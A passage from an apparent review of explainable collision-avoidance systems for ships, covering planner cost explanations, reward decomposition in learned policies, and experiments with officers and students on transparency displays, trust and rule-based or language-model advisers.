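To write the explanation, the program subtracts each of the chosen manoeuvre's costs from the corresponding cost of the manoeuvre the officer expected. It selects the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage and puts it into a ready-made sentence. Jose and colleagues limited the explanation to one cost to avoid overloading the officer.

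A bare cost would mean little to the officer, so the program shows a related measure instead. It gives the distance at the closest point of approach for collision risk, the rule number for a breach of the COLREGs, and the size of the change for a departure from the autopilot's course.

The planner measures the closest approach along its simulated tracks, which include own ship's turn. This distance could cause confusion because it differs from the DCPA shown on a radar. Before the turn in the worked crossing, the radar would show 0.7 miles and the planner perhaps about 3 miles.

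The officer also needs the explanation before the manoeuvre starts. The program therefore simulates all the ships five seconds ahead, reruns the planner, and repeats both steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, or until the predictions become too unreliable. If a target ship alters course in the meantime, the planner may never order the manoeuvre in the explanation.

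### When the named cost did not decide

The sentence is faithful in that it names a cost the planner did add up, but it can still mislead an officer about how much that cost mattered. Suppose a simpler planner has three costs, for collision risk, breaking a rule and deviating from the route. In two different encounters, it turns to starboard and the officer asks why it did not turn to port. The costs in this example are invented.

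| | Risk | Rule | Deviation | Total | Total without rule cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter A, starboard (chosen) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Encounter A, port (foil) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Encounter B, starboard (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Encounter B, port (foil) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The rule cost gives the starboard turn its largest advantage in both encounters, 6 points in A and 5 in B. The display would therefore show the same sentence for both, perhaps "Starboard turn preferred to port turn: Rule 15". But without the rule cost, the port turn would have won in encounter A, and the starboard turn would still have won in encounter B.

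If the target's officer agrees by radio, rightly or wrongly, to let own ship pass ahead, own ship's officer might need to know whether the rule penalty alone is preventing a port turn. The planner has no information about the call and still penalises the port turn for breaking the rule. In encounter A, that penalty is the only thing keeping own ship from turning to port. In encounter B, the starboard turn is still better on the planner's other criteria, so the officer has less reason to intervene.

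The planner already has the numbers to tell these cases apart. It could leave out the named cost, add up the rest for every candidate and check whether a different manoeuvre has the lowest total. In encounter A, the display could then add "Without this rule, own ship would turn to port". The planner should check the whole list again, because a third manoeuvre might have a lower total than both the chosen one and the one the officer expected.

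Two other remedies from research on reinforcement learning would help less. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes explanations by Sukkerd and colleagues that give both what a choice improved and what it worsened. For both encounters, such a message would read "Obeys Rule 15, but takes a longer detour". This is more candid, but it is still the same for A and B.

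*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) proposes a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose that in encounter C the chosen manoeuvre has penalties of 1 for risk, 0 for the rule and 6 for deviation, while the foil has penalties of 4, 4 and 1. The chosen manoeuvre's 4-point advantage on the rule does not outweigh its 5-point disadvantage on deviation, so the explanation must also include its 3-point advantage on risk. Jose and colleagues' method would include only the rule.

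In encounters A and B, however, the rule's advantage by itself outweighs the extra deviation, so the minimal explanation for both is again the rule alone. From this explanation, the officer can learn that the rule was enough to justify the choice, but not whether the choice depended on the rule.

### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the display with four mariners who held or had held management-level deck-officer certificates. The officers watched videos of four simulated encounters in calm weather on a ferry route. In each, the planner proposed a manoeuvre, and the officer could accept it, or decline it and take over. They could pause and rewind freely, although the researchers reminded them that the situation was urgent.

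Own ship was a simulated 8-metre boat that can reach 34 knots. The planner had the other vessels' exact positions, and there was no land or shallow water to avoid. The other vessels held their courses throughout.

| Encounter | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Officer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vessel (trial 1) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| One vessel (trial 2) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
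| Two vessels head-on (trial 3) | Decline | Decline | Decline | Accept |
| Two crossing vessels, give way to one and stand on for the other (trial 4) | Accept | Decline | Accept | Accept |

The three officers who declined in trial 3 wanted to contact the other vessels and then carry out an alternative manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule. A better-worded explanation would not have changed their minds, because they could understand that the planner had rejected the alternative because of a rule and still prefer it once the other vessels had agreed. The planner could neither make such an agreement nor take account of one.

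One officer said that the alternatives were particularly helpful in trial 3, where they made it easier to accept the proposal. This must have been officer 4, the only one who accepted. The other three saw the same display and refused. This does not necessarily mean the display failed, since a supervisor needs to understand a manoeuvre to reject it for good reasons.

Afterwards, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. They generally rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the planner's reasoning. They also generally rated having an alternative to compare favourably, and their overall preference was favourable. They were less certain that the information was enough to make a decision. Jose and colleagues suggest that the officers missed their usual tools, such as an electronic chart, radar plotting and a camera view.

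The ratings for reacting quickly suggested extra workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the screen made the manoeuvre clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times in complex encounters with several ships. Jose and colleagues conclude that a system might offer explanations only on request, or only in some encounters. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear.

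Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system could propose an initial alternative for the supervisor to replace. One officer saw no need for alternatives with reduced speed, since ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. The officers also asked for alternatives with different passing distances and times. A candidate with a fixed change of course cannot represent a later turn, so the planner would need more kinds of candidate to meet that request.

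One officer expected such comparisons to be most useful on large ships, which respond slowly and leave less room to correct a poor choice. The study used an 8-metre boat, so it could not test this.

Jose and colleagues warn that the favourable ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the display. No officer saw the encounters without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations changed any decisions. The proposals contained no deliberate errors, so it also cannot show whether an officer would have caught one. Jose and colleagues say that their claim about better decisions to accept or reject proposals needs further work.

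### What a critic can compare

For a learned policy, the critic is the obvious substitute for the planner's costs. But, as with the Osaka priorities, it can compare only single rudder orders followed by the policy's usual steering, not whole manoeuvres.

A single order changes the voyage very little. Suppose own ship is making 12 knots and the alternative order turns her to port at half a degree per second. After five seconds, her heading has changed by 2.5 degrees. If the policy then corrects the heading at the same rate, she ends up about 1.3 metres to the side of her original track. The critic would return almost the same value for both orders because the resulting voyages are almost identical.

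In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) describe a program that makes a simulated car on a motorway take its second-best action once, then lets the policy drive on for a few steps. The program shows a viewer the actual and alternative drives together. When they selected moments at which the actions' Q-values differed most, the car tended to return at once to its original path, so the two drives looked nearly the same.

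They expect a single forced action to matter even less when actions are continuous, as rudder angles are. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, but leave this to future work.

### Simulating the officer's alternative

A program can compare whole manoeuvres by simulating each one from the present situation, which is called a rollout. In one rollout, the policy steers throughout. In the other, own ship completes the officer's alternative before the policy takes over.

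In the worked crossing, an officer might ask why own ship does not wait five minutes before turning. Turning 45 degrees to starboard five minutes later would reduce the DCPA from 3.1 miles to 2.5. This answer is direct, uses familiar terms, and covers the kind of alternative that Jose and colleagues' participants asked for.

It is less obvious what own ship should do if the alternative goes badly halfway through. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) turns the user's question into a modified policy instead of a rigid list of actions. Each action the user asked about gets a bonus to its Q-value, large enough to outrank the policy's own choice. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the present situation, so the policy gradually resumes its normal behaviour. The bonus can also be set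 so that the policy may depart from the request when doing so leads to a better result later.

The program then simulates both policies, translates the results into events the user understands, and reports the events that happen under only one of the policies. In the paper's example, a character crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. For a ship, the events might be "crosses ahead of the target" or "passes within half a mile".

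Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people prepared examples of such explanations. The participants preferred explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of a single action, but the researchers point out that the problem was so simple that the best next step was usually obvious.

The main drawback is computing time. With a decision every five seconds, a 20-minute rollout takes 240 runs of the policy network, so comparing two manoeuvres takes 480. A small network can do this very quickly, but the result depends on what the other ships do. Repeating the comparison for 100 different guesses about their movements would take 48,000 runs, about as many as the full SHAP calculation described earlier.

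*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) raises the more basic objection that such explanations have no connection with how the agent ranks its actions. The actor in the worked crossing never simulated a later turn. The 2.5-mile figure shows that turning at once leaves more room, but the policy may have turned for some other reason. The paper's solution is an agent that predicts a set of named quantities and ranks its actions using only those predictions.

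An officer deciding whether to take over may only need to know what will happen. The officer needs to know why the policy chose this manoeuvre to predict how it will behave in the next encounter.

### Splitting the reward into reasons

Reward decomposition is the closest counterpart to the planner's separate costs. The designers divide the reward into named components, such as risk, rule and deviation, and train the critic to estimate each one separately:

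*Q* = *Q*(risk) + *Q*(rule) + *Q*(deviation)

The program can then subtract one action's values from another's and show the differences as bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a reward difference explanation.

After each step, the training program updates each component using that component's reward and its estimate for the next situation. The estimate must assume that the next action is the one the whole policy ranks highest, so that all the components predict the same future. In an earlier method, hybrid reward architecture, each component's estimate instead assumes the action that component ranks highest.

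Juozapaitis and colleagues show a problem with this training in a small grid world with gold and a treasure. Standing next to the treasure, the agent repeatedly walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the gold component was calculated as if the agent could still go back for the gold, which it never did. In a ship's policy, a deviation component trained this way would be calculated as if own ship headed straight for the waypoint from the next step on, and the risk component as if she kept clear of everyone, so the bars would be based on two voyages that she cannot make at once.

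Random actions during training can also distort the bars. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an agent playing a simple war game predicted heavy losses from damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these values while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and it kept them after exploration stopped. A ship's critic trained in a similar way could overstate the danger of a safe manoeuvre because of erratic steering that occurs only in training.

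Both of these agents chose from a short list of actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to an actor and critic with continuous actions, which a rudder needs. The first version performed markedly worse than the same algorithm with an undivided critic. After two changes to the training, it did about as well as the undivided version across eight standard simulated tasks.

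MacGlashan and colleagues also measure a component's influence, meaning how much the agent's decision would change if that component were removed. A component can have a large value but little influence, for instance if the risk to own ship is the same whichever way she turns. Removing the rule component would reverse the choice in encounter A but not in encounter B, a difference that the one-sentence template does not show.

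With a learned policy, the values of the remaining components are still based on own ship later steering as a policy trained with the rule would. They therefore do not show what a policy trained without the rule would have done.

### What the components could say about a ship

Nobody appears to have shown officers a collision-avoidance policy with separate values for risk, rules and deviation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only ten works across all fields that explain actions through expected reward, mainly by decomposing it. The closest example on ships is the per-ship critic of Yoshioka and Hashimoto, but their reward has no rule term.

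Larsen and colleagues' risk index would be more useful for this comparison, because a separate value for its bearing factor would show when the heavier penalty for targets to starboard favoured one turn over another. The bar for that value would need a label such as "bearing of target", since "Rule 15" would overstate what it shows.

The important bars might also be ones that designers never meant an officer to see. Many rewards include shaping terms, which are small extra rewards that guide the learner towards the goal. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these terms dominated almost all the decisions of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Even close to the ground, the agent fired its engine because of the shaping terms for speed and distance, and the penalty for crashing had little effect.

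A learned policy can also choose a manoeuvre that scores worse than the officer's on the policy's own measure. This cannot happen with Jose and colleagues' planner if the foil is on its list, because the planner always takes the candidate with the lowest total. Training an actor does not guarantee that. Suppose the components, written as penalties, are 3, 0 and 6 for the chosen manoeuvre and 4, 2 and 1 for the foil. The foil is better, with a total of 7 against 9. The one-sentence template would still print "Rule 15" as the reason, because the chosen manoeuvre does best on the rule. A display for a learned policy should compare the totals first and show the officer if the foil scores better.

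### Whether people understand the bars

Experiments with non-experts suggest that people can learn from reward bars, within limits. Anderson and colleagues asked 124 people to predict an agent's moves in their war game. Some saw reward bars after each move, some saw maps of what the agent was responding to, and others saw both or neither. People who saw the bars later gave better descriptions of how the agent worked. Only eight participants noticed that the agent went too far to avoid hurting its own side, and all eight had seen the bars.

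But at three of the 14 decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. Some of the people with both wrote that they had too much to take in. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted the move correctly. The officer who ignored the text in a simple encounter behaved much like them.

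Amitai and colleagues combined reward bars with their simulated alternatives. They asked 115 people to work out what a car's policy valued most, such as speed or changing lanes. Participants who saw both got 64 per cent of the answers right, compared with 45 per cent for those who saw only the bars, 42 per cent for those who saw only the simulated alternative and 31 per cent for those who saw neither.

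In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation. They again did best with the combination, but 26 of them ranked it last. If deck officers are similar, designers who rely on their ratings could reject the display that would help officers most.

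## Experiments on what officers need to see

Amitai and colleagues' rankings showed that people do not always prefer the display that helps them most, so researchers need to measure what officers understand as well as ask what they like. Researchers have done both with seafarers, but mostly using conventional advisers or displays they drew themselves. These studies can show which information helps an officer supervise a manoeuvre, but not whether a learned policy could supply it.

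### Three layers on a radar picture

Koen van de Merwe, of the ship classification society DNV and the University of South-Eastern Norway, led some of the most systematic work. Van de Merwe's team first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a person needs to know to supervise automatic collision avoidance. Showing all this information at once would probably overload the supervisor, so the researchers had to decide which information should come first.

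In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) used a simple model in which a person acquires information, analyses it, makes a decision and carries it out. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, so they put the decision in the basic layer and worked backwards from there.

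| Layer | What it adds to the radar picture |
|---|---|
| Decision | Planned track for the next 18 minutes, current and next actions, and "GW" if own ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | Colours for the ships that matter, the type of encounter, the room own ship has to manoeuvre, and the factors behind her safe speed |
| Acquisition | A symbol and a ship type for every detected target, and the state of the sensors |

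In one example, own ship meets another ship head-on and plans to turn 12 degrees to starboard. The analysis layer colours the oncoming ship red because she would pass too close. It colours a third ship orange because the system took her into account during the avoiding manoeuvre. A display that ranked ships only by their present DCPA could fail to highlight a ship that matters only once own ship turns.

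The supervisor can also judge the turn before it begins. Twelve degrees is less than the 20 degrees Krasowski and Althoff chose as the minimum for a readily apparent turn, and an officer could object to it without knowing why the system chose it.

The displays were concept illustrations laid over traffic from a desktop simulator. The paper doesn't describe a planner or policy behind them, so the automation was simulated for the study.

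Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations for the experiment. In simple ones, own ship could turn in any direction, while in complex ones, obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres. Own ship was never in conflict with more than one ship at a time, so even the complex situations involved no conflicting duties. None included bad weather or technical failures. The situations therefore did not cover encounters like the last one that Jose and colleagues showed their officers, in which own ship had to give way to one ship and stand on for another.

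Two licensed navigators spent a day and a half checking the traffic situations. Two others looked at five situations with the layers added and talked through what they saw. The researchers wanted to know how these navigators thought the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. This distinction matters for supervision because an officer can understand a system's plan and still disagree with it.

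### What the layers changed

Thirty-four navigators took part in the main experiment, which the group published in 2024. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The thesis concludes that supervisors should be able to see the system's reasoning. Its summary gives the effects for the whole experiment, without separating simple from complex traffic.

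The workload result is encouraging, because the researchers had worried about overloading the supervisor. Earlier findings from other safety-critical fields were mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), a review of 17 studies by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, describes one experiment in which people looked at the display for longer when it showed more about the system's reasoning. In another, people reported a higher workload, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text they had to read. Other studies found no difference in workload, or a reduction.

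In a 2023 talk, van de Merwe summed up the review's findings as promising for supervisors but left collision avoidance an open question. The results from the 34 navigators partly answer it, at least for a display that consists mostly of tracks, colours and abbreviations. Explanations in full sentences or a set of reward bars for every manoeuvre would take longer to read and might well add to the workload.

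*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators. Madsen and colleagues designed their own transparency layers from labels, diagrams and simulations. They call the automation an AI system, but their summary does not specify whether it was learned, conventional or simulated.

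The experimenters measured situation awareness with a standard technique, in which they froze the simulation, hid the displays and asked questions. The questions covered all three levels, so a navigator might have to say where a target ship was, whether it posed a risk of collision, and where it would be in five minutes.

The participants preferred the layers that helped them with the third level, looking ahead. But the layers did not improve awareness equally at all levels, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. One possible reason is that someone who can watch a simulation of the next ten minutes has less need to predict what will happen. This would save effort when the simulation was right, but if it was wrong, the officer might have no prediction of their own to compare it with.

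### Trying out a conventional adviser

In a test of Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a commercial product from the marine technology company Wärtsilä, navigators also valued help with looking ahead (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*). AIM is a conventional adviser that calculates a change of course or speed from limits on the CPA and TCPA, which in this study were half a mile and 20 to 24 minutes. It draws its suggestion on the electronic chart and can play the manoeuvre forward in time.

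Nineteen Swedish navigators tried AIM in a full-mission bridge simulator. Seven were final-year students, and the rest included officers, pilots and instructors. They worked in groups of three, each steering one of three ships in the same traffic. They had AIM in some runs but not in others. Each run lasted about 25 minutes, and the researchers interviewed each group at the end of the day.

The navigators saw AIM as an advisory tool for visualising how traffic could unfold, which Aylward and colleagues say is difficult for most navigators. Its predictions were limited because AIM assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, whereas in these runs people were steering the other two ships and could turn at any moment. AIM kept recalculating, so a suggestion could change while the officer was considering it.

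Before the test, 15 of the 19 were also positive or very positive about automated decision support, and none were negative. Aylward and colleagues cite a 2018 Nautilus Federation survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals, in which 85 per cent considered unmanned, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety. The questions were different, and officers may well welcome advice on their own bridge but object to unmanned ships.

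### Importance scores in front of seafarers

None of these displays resembled the output of an explanation method for neural networks. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) came closer. Its online survey showed seafarers a "maritime assistant" that recommended a decision and scored how important rudder and speed had been to that decision. The researchers prepared the images themselves, so the scores did not come from a policy or planner, and the assistant was always right by design.

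Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or watch officers, and 31 of the 62 who reported their sea time had more than six years. Participants imagined being a master who arrives on the bridge after the watch officer has called too late. They first wrote down what they would do based on chart and traffic images, then saw the same images with the assistant's output. One scenario was a clear encounter, and the other was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

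Participants generally found the output easy to understand. They tended to disagree with statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements that they could trust it. Their trust was almost the same in the ambiguous scenario as in the clear one. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because their own decisions generally matched the expected ones.

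Everyone rated the assistant after seeing its scores, with no comparison group, so the ratings do not show that the scores helped. Participants could also find an output easy to understand without understanding the system behind it. The researchers could have tested their understanding of the system by asking them to predict the assistant's decision in a new encounter.

A statistical analysis found that the questionnaire measured three separate things, so the ratings of the explanations were hard to combine into a single score. The items on whether the explanations and decisions had been useful were among those on which participants differed most.

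In their comments, participants valued the assistant as an extra aid to situation awareness and as a way to give young officers confidence. They worried about failed sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, and traffic with one encounter after another. Several feared that junior officers would rely on the assistant too much and never learn to judge traffic themselves. One wrote that the watch officer "would stop thinking by himself", which is similar to the passivity Madsen and colleagues observed.

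Older and more experienced participants did not trust the assistant significantly less than the others. The differences between age groups came close to significance in the ambiguous scenario, so a larger sample might have shown an effect there.

### What officers use and what networks provide

These displays repeatedly show information that officers already work with, including the closest point of approach, own ship's intended track, the applicable rule and the time of the next manoeuvre. Methods for explaining neural networks produce other information, little of which translates directly into these terms.

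| The officer's question | Answer on a transparency display | Nearest output from a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| How close will we pass? | Predicted CPA | Danger score, which also counts lost progress |
| Where will own ship go? | Planned track | One rudder order, lasting five seconds |
| Who gives way? | Type of encounter and "GW" | Attention weight, or the share given to a target's bearing |
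| When will she turn? | A point on the planned track | None |

Suppose that in the worked crossing a display attributes 60 per cent of the rudder order to the target's bearing and 40 per cent to her distance. A turn of 45 degrees to starboard, astern of the target, and a turn of 45 degrees to port, across her bow, could both have these shares, so an officer could not tell from them which turn own ship was about to make. The figures might help a developer find out why a network had started turning late, but the officer needs to know on which side the ships will pass.

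Designers could supply most of what the officer wants without looking inside the network. They can calculate the CPA from the sensor data, use a rollout to produce an intended track and the time of the next turn, and use a separate program to work out which rule applies. In their review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues recommend similar displays, with CPA and TCPA warnings on the chart and a way to trace decisions back to the rules.

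The "GW" label would suit a planner that selects its manoeuvres by rule, but for the Osaka policy it would be another unfaithful reason. The display could show the rule and the simulated track separately, as in "Rule 15 requires own ship to give way. Simulated track: 5 degrees to starboard". Both statements would be accurate if the rule program had classified the encounter correctly and the simulation used the current policy. They would let an officer see that the turn was too small, but would not explain why the policy preferred it.

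### Trust and wrong advice

Researchers often justify transparency by the need for trust. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset point out in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* that people are often reluctant to rely on systems they do not fully understand. But greater trust makes a ship safer only when the system is right. When it is wrong, the supervisor has to notice, and an explanation that makes every manoeuvre sound reasonable could make the error harder to spot.

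There is little evidence from officers on this point. Neither Jose and colleagues nor Jirak and colleagues included deliberate errors for participants to catch. The passive tendency in Madsen and colleagues' experiments is a warning sign, but it does not show how many errors participants missed.

The closest test, reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), had psychology students play a simplified collision-avoidance game with an advisory program called Caskade. Caskade, a conventional program, scored a left and a right turn on safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, and recommended the better one. The researchers deliberately made some of its recommendations wrong. The students had eight seconds to act after each recommendation and could not change speed.

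In one experiment with 56 students, half also saw Caskade's confidence level for its advice. The program made more errors and displayed lower confidence in difficult encounters.

| Encounters | Number | Wrong recommendations | Confidence shown | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0 | 75–80% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 3 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 5 | 65–69% | 64% |

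The confidence figures made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice. Students who saw the figures followed wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They followed correct advice 76 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the other group.

The figures may be part of the reason. They varied by only 15 percentage points, although Caskade was always right in easy encounters and wrong in about two-fifths of the difficult ones. A student who saw 67 per cent in one encounter and 77 per cent in another had little indication of how much the risk of bad advice had changed. More accurate figures might have worked better.

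According to the printed miss distances, students who followed wrong advice passed about 57 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who rejected it passed only about 21 pixels away. Either these figures are swapped or the "wrong" advice was not the more dangerous choice. If the advice was no more dangerous, some rejections may not have been good judgement.

Pharmer and colleagues' other experiment gives some evidence that explanations help. Before the game, they told 72 students which three factors Caskade considered, including the collision regulations. The students followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in an earlier study that used a version of Caskade without the regulations. More of them also followed correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule (61 per cent, compared with 48 per cent).

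Both changes are improvements, but the program had changed along with the instructions, so the improvements cannot be attributed to the explanation alone. In the new experiment, the students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice (68 versus 72 per cent).

Evidence from other fields also suggests that transparency does more than raise trust. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which pooled earlier experiments. It found that transparency made people and automation more accurate together, both in normal operation and when the automation failed, though people also depended on the automation more. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators benefited when displays showed what automatic controls on individual components were doing.

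Reported trust is also a poor predictor of what people will do. In the experiment with 72 students, the correlation between reported trust and following the advice was 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation. A survey in which officers say they trust a display therefore does not show how often they would let a bad turn continue.

To test whether explanations help officers judge manoeuvres, researchers would have to show them correct and incorrect ones, with and without explanations, and count how often they accept an incorrect manoeuvre and how often they reject a correct one. Both counts are needed because an officer who rejected every manoeuvre would catch all the errors but would be no help as a supervisor.

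### When the planned track is enough

An officer may not need an explanation in a simple encounter, like the participant in Jose and colleagues' study who largely ignored the text. In the worked crossing, a display could show a 45-degree turn to starboard, a closest approach of 3.1 miles and the target passing ahead. The officer could check all of this against the rules without knowing why the policy chose that turn.

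A planned track can also reveal a bad decision. If the Osaka policy were about to turn for the same target coming from port, the officer could see from the track, before the turn began, that the turn would break Rule 17. The officer would not need to know how the policy was trained.

The track is less useful once the other ship stops moving as the simulation assumed. If the target turned towards own ship two minutes later, the display would draw a new track, but the officer would have had no warning of how the policy would respond. The designers could simulate such cases in advance and draw a track for each. A single target that might hold her course, turn to port or turn to starboard would require three tracks, but three such targets would require 27, far too many to read.

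A faithful explanation could replace many of these tracks. An officer who knew that the policy would always turn to starboard for a ship crossing from starboard could predict several tracks at once. Explanations are therefore more valuable in crowded waters, where they are also hardest to produce and read. In open water with one target, showing an accurate track is probably a better use of the screen.

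### Several ships and a few minutes

A remote supervisor may not be looking at the track when it changes. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of organising remote supervision. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive-control operator stays on standby until the system sends a request for help.

A backup operator can catch an error that the system has not detected, so they need to see the track and the CPA all the time. An operator on standby needs a short account of the situation at handover, including what the system has already tried. They could not catch an error the system had not detected, because it would never call them. Zhang and colleagues' review found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

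The simulator study by Veitch and colleagues showed that watching several ships makes both jobs harder. Time can also run out quickly. In the crossing used to illustrate Krasowski and Althoff's mask, the mask first requires a turn with seven minutes and about two miles left.

Suppose the system calls a supervisor at that point and own ship fails to turn. If the supervisor took the three minutes that masters estimated for an emergency call, four minutes and about 1.1 miles would remain. If the supervisor first had to spend three minutes on another ship's call, only one minute and less than a third of a mile would remain. A remote operator might get oriented faster than a master called from a cabin, but might know less about the ship than someone who has been aboard for weeks.

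Reliable automation can also slow a takeover, at least on the road. *When more is less* reports an experiment with 48 people on automated cars in which the driver must be ready to take control. People took longer to take over with a highly reliable in-car assistant than with an unreliable one, and the amount of information the assistant gave also affected how long they took. Ships' officers usually have more warning than drivers, but a supervisor who has seen a policy handle hundreds of crossings correctly may be just as slow to doubt how it handles the next one.

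Zhang and colleagues propose a display that would estimate the supervising operator's state and use the estimate to decide what to explain and when. They discuss measuring workload through brain activity, among other methods. Such a display could spare a busy operator unnecessary detail, but it might also hide information that would have prompted them to intervene.

A simpler aid would list the ships by the time of their next planned manoeuvre. With an 18-minute track for each ship, a supervisor could look at the most urgent one before it began to turn, instead of waiting for an alarm. But if a target departed from its assumed course, a ship could move from the bottom of the list to the top.

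## Explanations in sentences: rule-based advisers and language models

At a handover, officers usually describe the situation in words. Some advisory programs do the same by inserting names and numbers into sentences their programmers wrote. Others use a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, which can produce sentences about situations nobody planned for. The two kinds of sentences may look alike, but they relate to the advice differently.

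### An adviser made of rules

*Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, by El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues, describes IXDSS, an adviser from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). IXDSS is rule-based rather than learned. Its developers wrote it in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows from the facts.

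The facts come from AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their positions, courses and speeds. For each nearby ship, IXDSS works out which sector she is in (ahead, astern, port or starboard), how she is moving relative to own ship, and whether she will pass close. It then checks which of five encounters the facts fit: head-on, crossing, being crossed, overtaking or being overtaken. In the worked crossing, it would advise own ship to give way if it counted a DCPA of 0.7 miles as close.

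The officer can choose how much explanation to see. The summary names the encounter, the rule and the ship that must give way. The detailed version adds the main conditions, such as both ships being power-driven. The longest version lists every fact behind the conclusion, 11 in the printed example of a give-way crossing. El-Mihoub and colleagues warn that the full list may overwhelm inexperienced users.

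The listed facts are a faithful explanation, because the program used them to reach its advice. The summary and the detailed version are templates, like the sentences that Jose and colleagues generate from planner costs, and templates can contain their own mistakes. In the detailed text of the printed example, the target is on own ship's port side, yet own ship must give way under Rule 15. The geometry in the list of facts is correct, and so is the advice, but own ship would have to stand on if the target were crossing from port. The printed code for another crossing message names the wrong ship as the one that must give way. These may be errors in the paper and not in the program, but developers need to test the sentences as well as the advice.

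IXDSS also has a "what if" function for exploring alternative situations, although the paper gives little detail on how it works. Rules are well suited to this because if an officer moved the target from starboard to port, the program could apply the same rules to the new facts and give exactly the advice it would give in that encounter.

### How well IXDSS did

The researchers tested IXDSS on 101 pairs of ships from a published set of encounters. They tried angles from 4 to 12 degrees either side of the bow for the sector "ahead", because the COLREGs do not define its width. With angles between 7.25 and 8.25 degrees, IXDSS identified 99 per cent of the encounters from the facts alone. It reached 100 per cent when neighbouring sectors could overlap by 2 to 5 degrees.

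They found these settings using the same encounters they used for the test. The perfect score therefore shows that suitable settings exist, but not how often IXDSS would be right in new traffic. The data were also complete and consistent. IXDSS judges each pair of ships separately, so it cannot resolve conflicting duties towards two targets.

Seventeen university students, all new to navigation tools, then gave their views on the explanations. Of these, 59 per cent said they trusted the advice less when it came without an explanation. Most kinds of explanation raised trust or made no difference, but counterfactual explanations sometimes lowered it. El-Mihoub and colleagues suggest that the students saw different advice for similar situations as inconsistent. The study included no mariners, who might react differently because an officer would expect the advice to change when a target moves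 from starboard to port.

### Language models that recommend a manoeuvre

*Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two language models with ordinary programs that read the ship's sensors, calculate the DCPA and TCPA, and turn the results into text. A small model proposes a manoeuvre, and a model about ten times larger checks the proposal against the rest of the situation and makes the final recommendation.

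The researchers trained the small model on 5,000 encounters labelled by type and 150,000 encounters between three ships, built from recorded coastal traffic. Experienced captains had refined and validated the manoeuvres. The sample answer describes the encounter, identifies the ship that must give way and gives a new heading to steer. A model trained on such examples learns to write a reason along with the heading, whether or not the reason helps it find the heading.

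In simulation, Navigation-GPT avoided collisions in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. In one head-on encounter, the other ship failed to turn, and own ship, a 305-metre tanker, cleared it by 0.16 miles, slightly less than the tanker's length. Few officers would call that a safe distance under Rule 8. Captains also assessed 500 of the system's outputs, but the paper reports neither their verdict nor a rate of compliance with the COLREGs.

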